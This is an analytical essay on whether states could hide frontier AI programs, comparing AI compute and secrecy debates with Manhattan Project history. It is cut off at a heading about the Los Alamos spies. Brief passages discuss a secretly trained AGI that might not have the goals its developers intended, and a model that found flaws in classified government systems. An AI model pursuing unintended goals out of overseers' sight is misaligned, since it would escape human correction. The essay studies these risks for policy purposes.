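# Could a State Keep Its Most Powerful AI Systems Secret?

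## What it means to keep an AI system off public channels

A frontier model is an AI system at or near the limit of what any developer can build at the time. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, have made nearly all the known ones. Outsiders have been able to follow the field closely because companies want customers and researchers want credit. They learn of new systems through public channels: product releases, paid access, published weights, papers, benchmark scores and company reports.

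A state that built a system for its own use would not need public channels. Outsiders would then have to look for residual signals, the traces a program leaves even if it releases nothing: power use, purchases, missing researchers, or the system's effects once it is in use.

### Making and running a frontier model

A developer first buys or rents specialized chips, usually tens of thousands of them. The chips sit in a data center, which supplies electricity, cooling and fast connections between them. In pre-training, the chips process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next token well. The final parameters, called weights, form a file small enough to fit on a few disks.

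In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program. An automatic check or another model scores each attempt, and further training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Running the finished model, called inference, also needs chips, and the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. Releasing the model is a separate decision, and none of the earlier steps requires it.

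Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications. Training compute is the total spent on training one model. A common estimate for pre-training is six operations for every parameter and every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model far behind today's frontier, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 16,000 H100s would need about ten weeks to train the model. Because developers use many kinds of chip, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

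One megawatt is roughly the average power demand of 800 American homes. An H100 chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or about twice that with its share of servers, networking and cooling, so the 16,000 chips need about 22 megawatts. These figures do not translate directly into capability, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires.

### What outsiders learn from each channel

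| Public channel | What an outsider can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Product release | What the system can do on any task a user cares to try | Its size and design, and abilities that the developer blocked before release |
| Paid access | The same, through thousands of automated tests; also speed and price | The developer's profit or loss on each answer |
| Published weights | The exact number of parameters and the design; anyone with enough chips can run and modify the model | Usually the training data and much of the training method |
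| Papers | The method, sometimes with the amount of data and the number of chips | Whatever the authors left out |
| Benchmark scores | How the system compares with others on the same tasks | How well it does ordinary work, and whether it saw the test questions in training |
| Company reports | Results of safety tests, spending, sometimes systems not yet on sale | Anything the company prefers to keep back |

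Price is the least direct of these clues. Few firms sell below cost for long, so the price of an answer puts a rough ceiling on what it costs to produce. But AI companies that rely on investors' money may sell at a loss for years.

Government testers used to add to this public knowledge. In the United States they no longer do, at least for now, because the small Commerce Department center that assesses AI models has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Six large companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is not yet clear whether those auditors will publish anything.

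### Three degrees of secrecy, three secrets

An unreleased system is one that its developer uses or tests but does not offer to the public. Outsiders may well know it exists. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold systems far more advanced than the ones they sell, according to an Axios story that TRT Haber relayed in *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*. In a classified program, the law keeps the contents secret, though the state may admit the program exists. In a covert program, the state hides or denies the program itself, often by using a front, a civilian body with a believable public purpose. The Soviet Union, for example, hid Biopreparat's biological weapons work behind such institutes.

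At any of these degrees, a state may be keeping up to three secrets: that the program exists, how capable its systems are, and how its staff made them. One of these can become known while another stays secret.

The existence of the American program for testing frontier models is public knowledge. President Trump created it in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) is to judge the cyber capabilities of AI models. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, so what the agency learns about those capabilities can stay secret.

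The NSA disclosed that AI can threaten encryption but kept the method secret. It announced that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one, as Daily Sabah reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Other states now know that such discoveries are possible, which can help their mathematicians decide what to work on. The Manhattan Project's methods, by contrast, leaked while most Americans did not know the project existed, because Soviet spies were passing on its designs.

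A state needs different measures to hide an AI system's method, its capability and its data center. Compartmentation, which limits each worker to the information their own task requires, protects the method fairly well. A state can hide the capability from the general public by releasing nothing. Neither measure hides a large data center. Human intelligence, meaning information from spies, defectors, whistleblowers and careless talk, can expose all three.

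### What counts as decisive

A secret system matters to other states only if it is strong enough to change what they can do. A system is decisive if having it would shift the balance of power between states, whether through military use, cyber operations or faster research. Very different systems could meet this definition, so a state might be able to hide one but not another.

A tool for breaking into computers is an example of a small deployment. An unnamed official told Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, that the model found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test with US intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had already made a stronger claim at a public hearing, that the tool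 "broke into almost all of our classified systems," but the official's milder account is safer to rely on. Even on that account, an agency that wanted to find flaws in a few hundred foreign systems could run a modest number of copies, collect the results and stop.

A system that automates research needs more chips and electricity. Its advantage comes entirely from the volume of work it does, so its owner would want to run thousands of copies for months and have additional chips for the experiments those copies propose.

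The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because Mythos is a general model that happens to be very good at finding software flaws. A state that needs a general frontier model to get a good cyber tool saves money on inference but very little on training. It could avoid most of the training cost by adapting weights that someone else published or by stealing better ones. Theft is plausible. According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times reported that the leading American labs are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, though Reuters could not verify the report. RAND wrote levels 4 and 5 with the hacking operations of capable states in mind.

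### Where states stood in late 2026

Nobody has publicly shown that any state has built a frontier model in secret. What governments visibly do is buy from companies.

Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* traces how commercial models reached classified American networks. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to deploy frontier models on those networks. In July 2025, four American companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million each. By May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Anthropic was no longer included. It had asked for limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

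The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic's models is some of the better evidence that it has no strong model of its own in general military use. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) and other reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off those models by September. The replacements came from OpenAI, xAI and other vendors. If the military had a better model of its own, it would have had an obvious substitute. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model," and another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. A secret model could still exist, since a covert program would be very unlikely to share its system with ordinary users.

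The quarrel also gives states a reason to want their own models, because vendors can attach conditions to theirs. OpenAI's Pentagon contracts, for example, rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon reportedly also plans to let companies train models on classified data. A model trained that way could be better at intelligence work than the public version, and tests of the public version would not reveal the difference.

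Most of the Pentagon's known AI work is more ordinary. It has more than 300 projects that use AI, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance, according to a review by congressional auditors covered in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Building AI into a weapon does not require training a frontier model. Details of the military's dealings with the labs come out slowly. Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on records that his outlet, The Intercept, had to sue to get.

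The US government is also building up its own computing power. In November 2025 it announced the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that applies AI to scientific research, with two dozen private partners including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic. These details come from The Drey Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the project, which also reports that the largest planned computer, Solstice, would have 100,000 Nvidia chips and use 200 megawatts. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, Solstice could repeat the Llama 3.1 training run in about eleven days. With so many partners, the program's existence would have been hard to keep secret.

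#### The undisclosed evaluation framework

The US government has been more secretive about how it examines other people's models. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order is not to be read as a licensing requirement, by its own terms. Cooperation began before the details were ready. The government worked with OpenAI ahead of the GPT-5.6 launch in July, according to Forlini (2026), and received a Google cyber model before its release.

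Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official confirmed the framework was complete by its August deadline. Forlini wrote that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with selected companies. In September, people who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026) said basic questions were still unanswered, including who reviews the models.

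Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first response was 132 pages, almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 the government withheld another 30 records in full, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

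The best description of those records is in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a small site's summary of the government's index. The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and 28 messages to AI labs about which partners may have early access. The government claimed the national security exemption for the framework, among other grounds, and that exemption applies only to classified material. But in August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) had described the framework as unclassified and unpublished. Either officials classified it later or the earlier description was wrong.

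None of this makes an AI system secret, because the models belong to companies that plan to release them and the government's head start lasts only about a month. But the NSA can now know more about a model's cyber capabilities than anyone who relies on public channels, and outsiders cannot check its judgment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticizes the lack of outside checks, noting that the same official sets the standard and decides who meets it.

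#### China and other states

The public record contains very little about Chinese state AI programs. China's commercial models are well known because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of them. American officials speak about the state's own work only in general terms. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said in October that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea "all have significant technical capability," according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*. His remark concerns general technical skill and doesn't establish whether China has a secret frontier model.

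Frudd also cites Anthropic's finding that a Chinese-linked operation used Claude to track Uyghurs and try to recruit them as spies. Some operators with links to the Chinese state evidently use American commercial tools. But Beijing would be very unlikely to trust these operators with a secret system, so their use of commercial tools is weak evidence about whether it has one.

The lack of any known case is hard to interpret, because a successful covert program would also be unknown. The absence is good evidence that no such program exists only if a real one would probably have been discovered by now.

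## Four views on whether a state could do it

Whether outsiders would have discovered a covert AI program by now depends on how hard such a program is to hide. Writers give four answers, but most addressed secrecy only while arguing about whether the United States should race China to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).

Superintelligence is the extreme case of a decisive system and probably the most expensive. Even if no state could hide a superintelligence project, a state might still be able to hide a cheaper system that is decisive because it can break into a rival's military networks.

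### A determined state could hide a decisive program

1. A state can take land and electricity without bidding for them, and it can close a site to visitors by making it a military base.
2. It can vet its researchers, watch them and imprison those who talk. As AI takes over more of the research, it needs fewer of them.
3. It can build and use a frontier model without releasing anything.
4. The secret has to last only until the system is strong enough to shift the balance of power, which could take months.
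5. So a determined state could hide a decisive program for long enough.

This view has few published defenders, and those who come near it write about companies. The closest is Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, and wrote its *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive job. He expects a company to train one and conceal it for some months while it automates the company's own research. In 2025 he guessed that developers typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expects them to try to wait longer with AGI, because disclosure could anger the public, spur competitors or lead the government to shut them down.

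Kokotajlo also expects the company to bring in the White House. An uninformed president might believe a whistleblower and stop the project, but one who already knew about it would see the whistleblower as a traitor and could help suppress or discredit the leak. A state program would have this protection from the start.

He does not think any of this would work against China. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and he expects Beijing to find out about an American AGI project whether or not the American public does. So he supports the view only for secrecy from the public, while a state that wants a military advantage cares more about what its rivals know.

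Kokotajlo thinks secrecy is feasible and opposes it. Under secrecy, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and he thinks they would most likely trust one that did not have the goals they intended. They would also hold unprecedented power. He once thought openness would speed up a dangerous race, but now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He wants companies to publish their internal test scores and safety arguments, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to the models they use internally. Such promises might restrain a company, but a government running its own program could decline to make them.

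*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is also about companies. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve their successors. The essay argues that companies might plausibly want to keep one secret if a few months of it could produce extremely powerful systems. It lists three objections: training might require contact with customers, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and the risk of leaks grows with the number of people who know. A state can address the last objection fairly well by threatening leakers with prison, but it has no special defense against foreign spies.

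The premise about resources is probably the weakest. A state with land, electricity and police still needs advanced AI chips, which only a handful of companies design and only a few factories make. The argument is therefore much stronger for a state that controls part of the chip supply than for one that has to smuggle chips in.

### A state could not hide a decisive program

1. A decisive system needs a huge number of chips and a great deal of power, in data centers that are hard to bury or disguise.
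2. The chips come from a few suppliers, and the researchers from a small group whose members know one another.
3. Rival states understand what is at stake, so they watch the buildings, the suppliers and the researchers, and they spy.
4. So rivals would learn of the program before it succeeded.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on a similar view. In this theory, if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. They would begin with espionage and could move on to cyberattacks or even missile strikes. A remote compound like those of the Manhattan Project would be hard to hide because it would be "easily observed by satellite," and burying the data centers would be costly.

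The theory depends on visibility, since nobody can sabotage a project they haven't found. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the theory against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that a state cannot easily put frontier data centers underground, because the centers hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off a great deal of heat. They also wrote that security at most AI companies is lax, and that protecting a project properly would take time and put it behind its competitors. They added that intelligence agencies spy on rival technology even when little is at stake.

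Their point about heat and size concerns protecting a data center from bombs. A state that only wants to avoid notice could leave the data center above ground and make it look like any other. Lax security at companies is also weak evidence about a state program designed for secrecy.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, addressed secrecy more directly. They start from the assumptions of people who want America to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and well informed. On those assumptions, they argue, an American project would invite attack, because China and Russia would see it as a threat to their nuclear deterrents. America could avoid a serious risk of war in only three cases:

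- Its rivals had not grasped what superintelligence means. In that case there would be no race to win.
- Its rivals thought they had a good enough chance of winning themselves. In that case America's lead would be dangerously small.
- It could mislead its rivals about how far it had got.

They reject the last possibility and conclude that China would probably realize that America was close. China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity, and try to steal the model itself. Better security would not make the project safe either, because rivals that could no longer keep pace by stealing the research might attack.

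Katzke and Futerman are a little quick to assume that observers who can see a project can also tell how close it is to success. Construction and power use show that a state is building something large, but they are much weaker evidence of what its models can do. Katzke and Futerman also argue that secrecy is unlikely for the same reasons that arms control looks promising. But two of the checks they propose, outside auditors and controls built into chips, need the state's cooperation. A state running a covert program would refuse both, which leaves satellites and whistleblowers. They concede in a footnote that their case would weaken if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms made training runs much smaller.

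The evidence on espionage comes mostly from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. One researcher told them of a running joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI lab. Harris and Harris concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, and might at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government did.

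Most of this is anonymous testimony, and parts of the report are redacted, so outsiders can't check the claim about every lab. The report does cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. It also found that American data centers depend on Chinese-made components, some of which China could use for surveillance, and that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals. Both would be security problems for a state program as well as a company.

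### A state could hide a program only by keeping it too small or too slow

1. Rivals can trace most AI chips through sales records and large data centers, so a state can hide only a small share of them.
2. With a small share of the chips, a program trains weaker models and runs fewer copies of them.
3. Advantage is relative. While the hidden program creeps forward, rivals with far more chips advance too.
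4. If the state adds enough chips to catch up, rivals notice.
5. So a state can hide a program only while it is too small or too slow to be decisive.

The best case for this comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in July 2026 to recommend a way to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree to take joint control of new chips, find all the existing ones and move them to data centers that each side can inspect. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the forecasters estimate about 1.5% of existing chips would escape the search. They also estimate that a cheating program using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

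Those estimates assume a deal that does not exist, under which American and Chinese inspectors can check chip companies' customer records and visit data centers. Without it, a Chinese agency would have a much harder time tracking American chips, as would an American agency tracking chips made in China, so each state might be able to hide a larger share. The scenario's legal projects also keep advancing, because the two governments raise the permitted level of AI together. A cheat therefore has to overtake programs with nearly all the world's chips, while a secret project in an unregulated race would only have to overtake whoever was ahead.

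The argument also gets weaker with time. Alexander warns that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that a dangerous model might one day need only the kind of hardware a university has. Anyone could then hide a few scattered supercomputers. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of the forecasters had "different intuitions" about covert projects while writing, and that the team still has "substantial uncertainty." The team thinks more work could improve the analysis a lot.

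Katzke and Futerman separately support the premise about relative advantage. They argue that if AI improves gradually, other states can keep up through their own projects and have time to spy on or attack a state that is pulling ahead. A slow program is therefore unlikely to give a state a decisive advantage, even if it stays hidden for years, unless there is a sudden breakthrough.

### A state could hide how capable its systems are, but not that the program exists

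1. Rivals can see large data centers and large purchases of chips.
2. The same data centers can serve chatbots, run scientific simulations or train a decisive system, and from outside these look much alike.
3. Capability also depends on algorithms, model design and data, which leave few physical traces.
4. A state can keep its test results secret and put out false ones.
5. So rivals would know that a program existed but could badly misjudge its systems.

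The fullest version is *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold. Arnold criticizes MAIM, which requires each state to know when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. He accepts that states should watch chips, computing power and data centers, but says these are unreliable indicators of progress.

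Arnold describes two ways American analysts could misjudge China's progress in AI. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design. The first mistake could lead to an unprovoked attack, and the second could let China win without an American response. A state might encourage the second mistake by spreading false information that understated its progress.

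Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American policymakers and developers in January 2025. DeepSeek had reportedly built it with far less money and infrastructure than American frontier models needed, partly through better algorithms. The case shows that analysts can misjudge a developer they already know. It is weaker evidence that a state can hide its capability on purpose, because DeepSeek publishes its models and was not trying to hide this one. A report Arnold quotes suggests that US intelligence had not gone beyond initial research, so the analysts may not have looked hard enough.

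Other critics of MAIM agree that rivals would struggle to judge progress. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, calls MAIM's limits on AI development unclear and "unmonitorable." Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers would notice in time that a rival was approaching superintelligence. If rivals can't judge a state's capability even when nobody is hiding it, it follows fairly naturally that the state could deliberately conceal it, though neither paper sets out to show this.

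Hendrycks and Khoja replied that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict in any race to superintelligence, so it was unfair to hold it against MAIM. That may be a fair defense of their theory, but in making it they conceded much of the criticism about visibility. They were more confident that rivals would have time to act, because in most projections fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

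Spies are the biggest problem for this view. An informant can describe what a model does in a sentence, while stealing the model requires copying very large files. Kokotajlo expects China to know roughly what American systems can do even without the weights or code. A state that wanted to hide what its models can do would therefore have to restrict test results at least as tightly as the models.

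The data center that Harris and Harris propose would suit such a state. They want America to be ready to build it at gigawatt scale, with security designed in from the start to stop China from stealing or crippling the project. It would need about 45 times the power of the 16,000-chip cluster described earlier. A site of that size would be very hard to hide, but good security might still keep the work inside secret.

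### Which views are compatible

| View | Can a state hide that a decisive program exists? | Can it hide how capable the systems are? | Can it hide how they were made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could hide a decisive program | Yes, at least for some months | Yes | Yes |
| It could not | No | Probably not | Probably not, because spies steal research |
| It could hide only a minor program | No | For a minor program, yes | Holders say little about this |
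| It could hide only capability | No | Yes | Probably, at least from satellites |

Someone can consistently believe that a state could hide a small program and that rivals would notice a large one but misjudge what it could do. The views on large programs conflict about what espionage would reveal. Katzke and Futerman think China would realize that America was close to superintelligence, while Arnold thinks either side could fail to notice that the other was close.

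The claim that a state could hide a decisive program outright is harder to reconcile with the other views, but they conflict less if the program is hidden behind a front. Suppose a state openly builds a large data center for weather forecasting and trains a secret model there at night. Rivals know about the building and perhaps the chips, but not about the program. That counts as hiding the program's existence, and it assumes that outsiders can't tell one use of a data center from another.

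Some of the disagreement also comes from different standards of success. Keeping a project secret from voters is easier than keeping it secret from a foreign intelligence service, and hiding its last six months is easier than hiding ten years of construction.

### The questions that divide them

1. How much computing power does a decisive system need? If it takes a large part of a country's chips, the case against secrecy is strong. If a few thousand chips are enough, most of that case collapses, along with the argument that a hidden program must be too small to matter. The answer may differ between a cyber tool and a system that automates research.

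2. Can outsiders find the buildings, and recognize what they are for? Satellites may be good at the first and poor at the second. A state could also spread the work over many ordinary sites, if training still runs well that way.

3. Do people and records give the program away? Someone has to sell the chips, and well-known researchers may stop publishing. Kokotajlo expects automation to reduce the number of people who need to know. But even a small staff includes people whom a foreign service can bribe or blackmail.

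4. How much does isolation slow the research? Katzke and Futerman warn that cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff closely could put off the best researchers. A program that excluded foreign nationals would lose many more. Kokotajlo also allows that a system might have to learn from millions of interactions with customers. If these losses are large, a state might keep its secret and still fall behind companies that work in the open.

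5. Can a state use the system without revealing it? Stealing documents or speeding up weapons research might attract little notice. A destructive cyberattack would attract a great deal, even if the victim could not tell what had caused it. And a state that wants to frighten its rivals with a new weapon has to let them know that it has one.

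## What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, and writers on secrecy cite it more than any other program. It is also a popular model for AI policy. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026).

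The project had three main sites. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium; reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium; and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. The Army ran all of it under General Leslie Groves. The table shows roughly what each audience knew just before the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945.

| Audience | Did it know that a large secret project existed? | Did it know that the aim was an atomic bomb? | Did it know how to build one? |
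|---|---|---|---|
| American public | Only near the sites, and from scattered rumors | No | No |
| Congress | Some members | Seven leaders from 1944, and probably a few more by 1945 | No |
| Most project workers | Yes, at least their own site | No | Only their own task |
| Germany | It had suspicions | It had heard a rumor | No |
| Japan | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Soviet Union | Yes | Yes | Largely |

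### How large the secret was

In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project*, a post on his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) points out that the workforce figure in most histories, about 125,000, is the number of people on the payroll at the peak in June 1944. Turnover was high, averaging 20% a month in Hanford's construction force. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project up to August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. At least 350,000 of them had therefore left before the first bomb fell, taking whatever they had learned with them.

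The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war. The B-29 bomber program cost about $3 billion, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. The Army could hide the money fairly easily at first because the war budget was so large.

Wartime records examined in Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* show that Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in August 1945, its busiest month of the war. That is an average of 269 megawatts, or about 0.9% of national generation. The best-known figure, one-seventh of national generation, is wrong. Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer for the project, gave it in his memoir, and the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside* sign still quotes him. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power system, because Oak Ridge's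 full capacity came to about 12% of the Authority's.

A gigawatt data center would take only about 0.2% of American electricity generation today, so it would stand out much more in regional grid figures than in national ones.

Popular accounts also exaggerate how much spying and sabotage investigators confirmed. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) reported 100 confirmed cases of espionage and 200 acts of sabotage. The project's own history, as quoted in FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, lists those as suspected cases. Investigators never definitely tied any sabotage to enemy agents. When they found nails driven through power cables at Oak Ridge, they blamed disgruntled employees.

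Manhattan Project agents did investigate more than 1,500 leaks, but most seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium 235. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

### How the Army kept it quiet

Scientists began the secrecy themselves. In 1939, refugee physicists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible. The Americans refused at first, but the war in Europe changed many minds, and from April 1940 a committee persuaded most physicists to withhold sensitive papers. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, covers this early effort and most of the Army's later methods.

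Groves called compartmentation "the very heart of security." The Army divided up factory blueprints so that no one could tell much about a plant from their share. It told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and had plant managers split their raw material orders among several firms. Workers at one Oak Ridge plant got a plausible but false explanation of what they were making. Many scientists hated compartmentation. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by 18 months, but Groves thought it made people more efficient.

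At Los Alamos, the rules were looser for senior scientists, who knew the most. Those with white badges could attend lectures in which J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, discussed the project's progress and main problems, according to the Nuclear Museum. Censors read all incoming and outgoing mail. The town was on no map, and families arrived by train under code names, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen* (2025) describes.

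The Army could not hide Oak Ridge and Hanford in the same way. It had forced many people off their land at Hanford, and some of the cases went to court, so total silence in the local papers would have looked strange. Groves let those papers print local news as long as it did not reveal what the sites were for. He wrote in his memoir, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, that the Knoxville papers carried mostly social notes about Oak Ridge.

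The national press censored itself. On June 28, 1943, the Office of Censorship asked all editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or any of a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. The request had no legal force. Groves had feared that such a request would do more harm than good, and every editor in the country did learn from it which subject was sensitive. The project's staff read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips.

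Congress paid for the bomb for more than a year without knowing it, because the money came from a general budget for Army engineering. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to hide without help from leaders in Congress. Officials briefed three House leaders in February and four senators in June, and these seven kept the project secret from nearly everyone else in Congress.

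Representative Albert Engel almost upset this arrangement in February 1945. He had heard rumors of waste and wanted to inspect the sites before he approved any more money. Secretary of War Henry Stimson talked him out of objecting on the House floor by promising him a visit. Engel and four other members toured Oak Ridge in May and came back ready to support the budget.

### What got out

#### The missing papers

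The scientists left a gap in the journals by withholding their papers. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He sent the physicist Igor Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin, according to the Nuclear Museum.

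Flyorov was right, but his letter probably mattered less than the legend suggests, because Soviet spies had been reporting on British bomb research since 1941. He could infer that a program existed and what it was for, but not how far it had got. The same would be true of someone who noticed that leading AI researchers had stopped publishing.

#### The first Soviet spies

Soviet intelligence reached the American laboratories in 1942. That October, a leading Communist on the West Coast told a party member at the Berkeley radiation laboratory to keep his job so that he could learn about the secret work there. By February 1943 the FBI knew that information from Berkeley was reaching the Soviets. Counterintelligence agents broke up the group responsible, then stopped another leak at Berkeley and one at the Chicago laboratory in 1944.

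According to the Manhattan Project's internal history, written in 1944, prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information (Aftergood 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). That assessment was based only on the spies the project had caught.

#### Newspapers and a science fiction story

Late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. At almost the same time, several Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft service about secret work at Oak Ridge on a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship got these stories withdrawn before they spread widely.

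*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives that label to a March 1944 article in the Cleveland Press. John Raper, a columnist who had vacationed in New Mexico, described a closed government city called Los Alamos. He named Oppenheimer as its chief, mentioned reports of tremendous explosions, and repeated a story about a beam that could stop airplane engines. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Groves himself thought a radio program about atomic explosions could have done the most damage.

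That same month, the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed "Deadline," a story by Cleve Cartmill about a bomb made with uranium 235. Agents questioned Cartmill and his editor, who had worked from physics published before the war.

The director of the Office of Censorship later called the project the "best-kept single secret of the war." History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* reports Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret in Washington.

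#### What Germany and Japan noticed

The Axis powers seem to have made little use of any of this. DVIDS's *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project (18 DEC 1943)*, a US military account, credits Army security with keeping both Germany and Japan unaware of the project until August 1945. That may be true of Japan, but it is too strong for Germany, whose intelligence service assigned an agent in Lisbon to find out about the project, though he turned out to be a double agent.

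In the summer of 1944, Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's atomic program, heard a report that the Americans might drop an atomic bomb on Dresden. He did not believe it, and later recalled that he could not imagine they had already managed the enormous industrial effort a bomb would take.

#### The spies at Los Alamos

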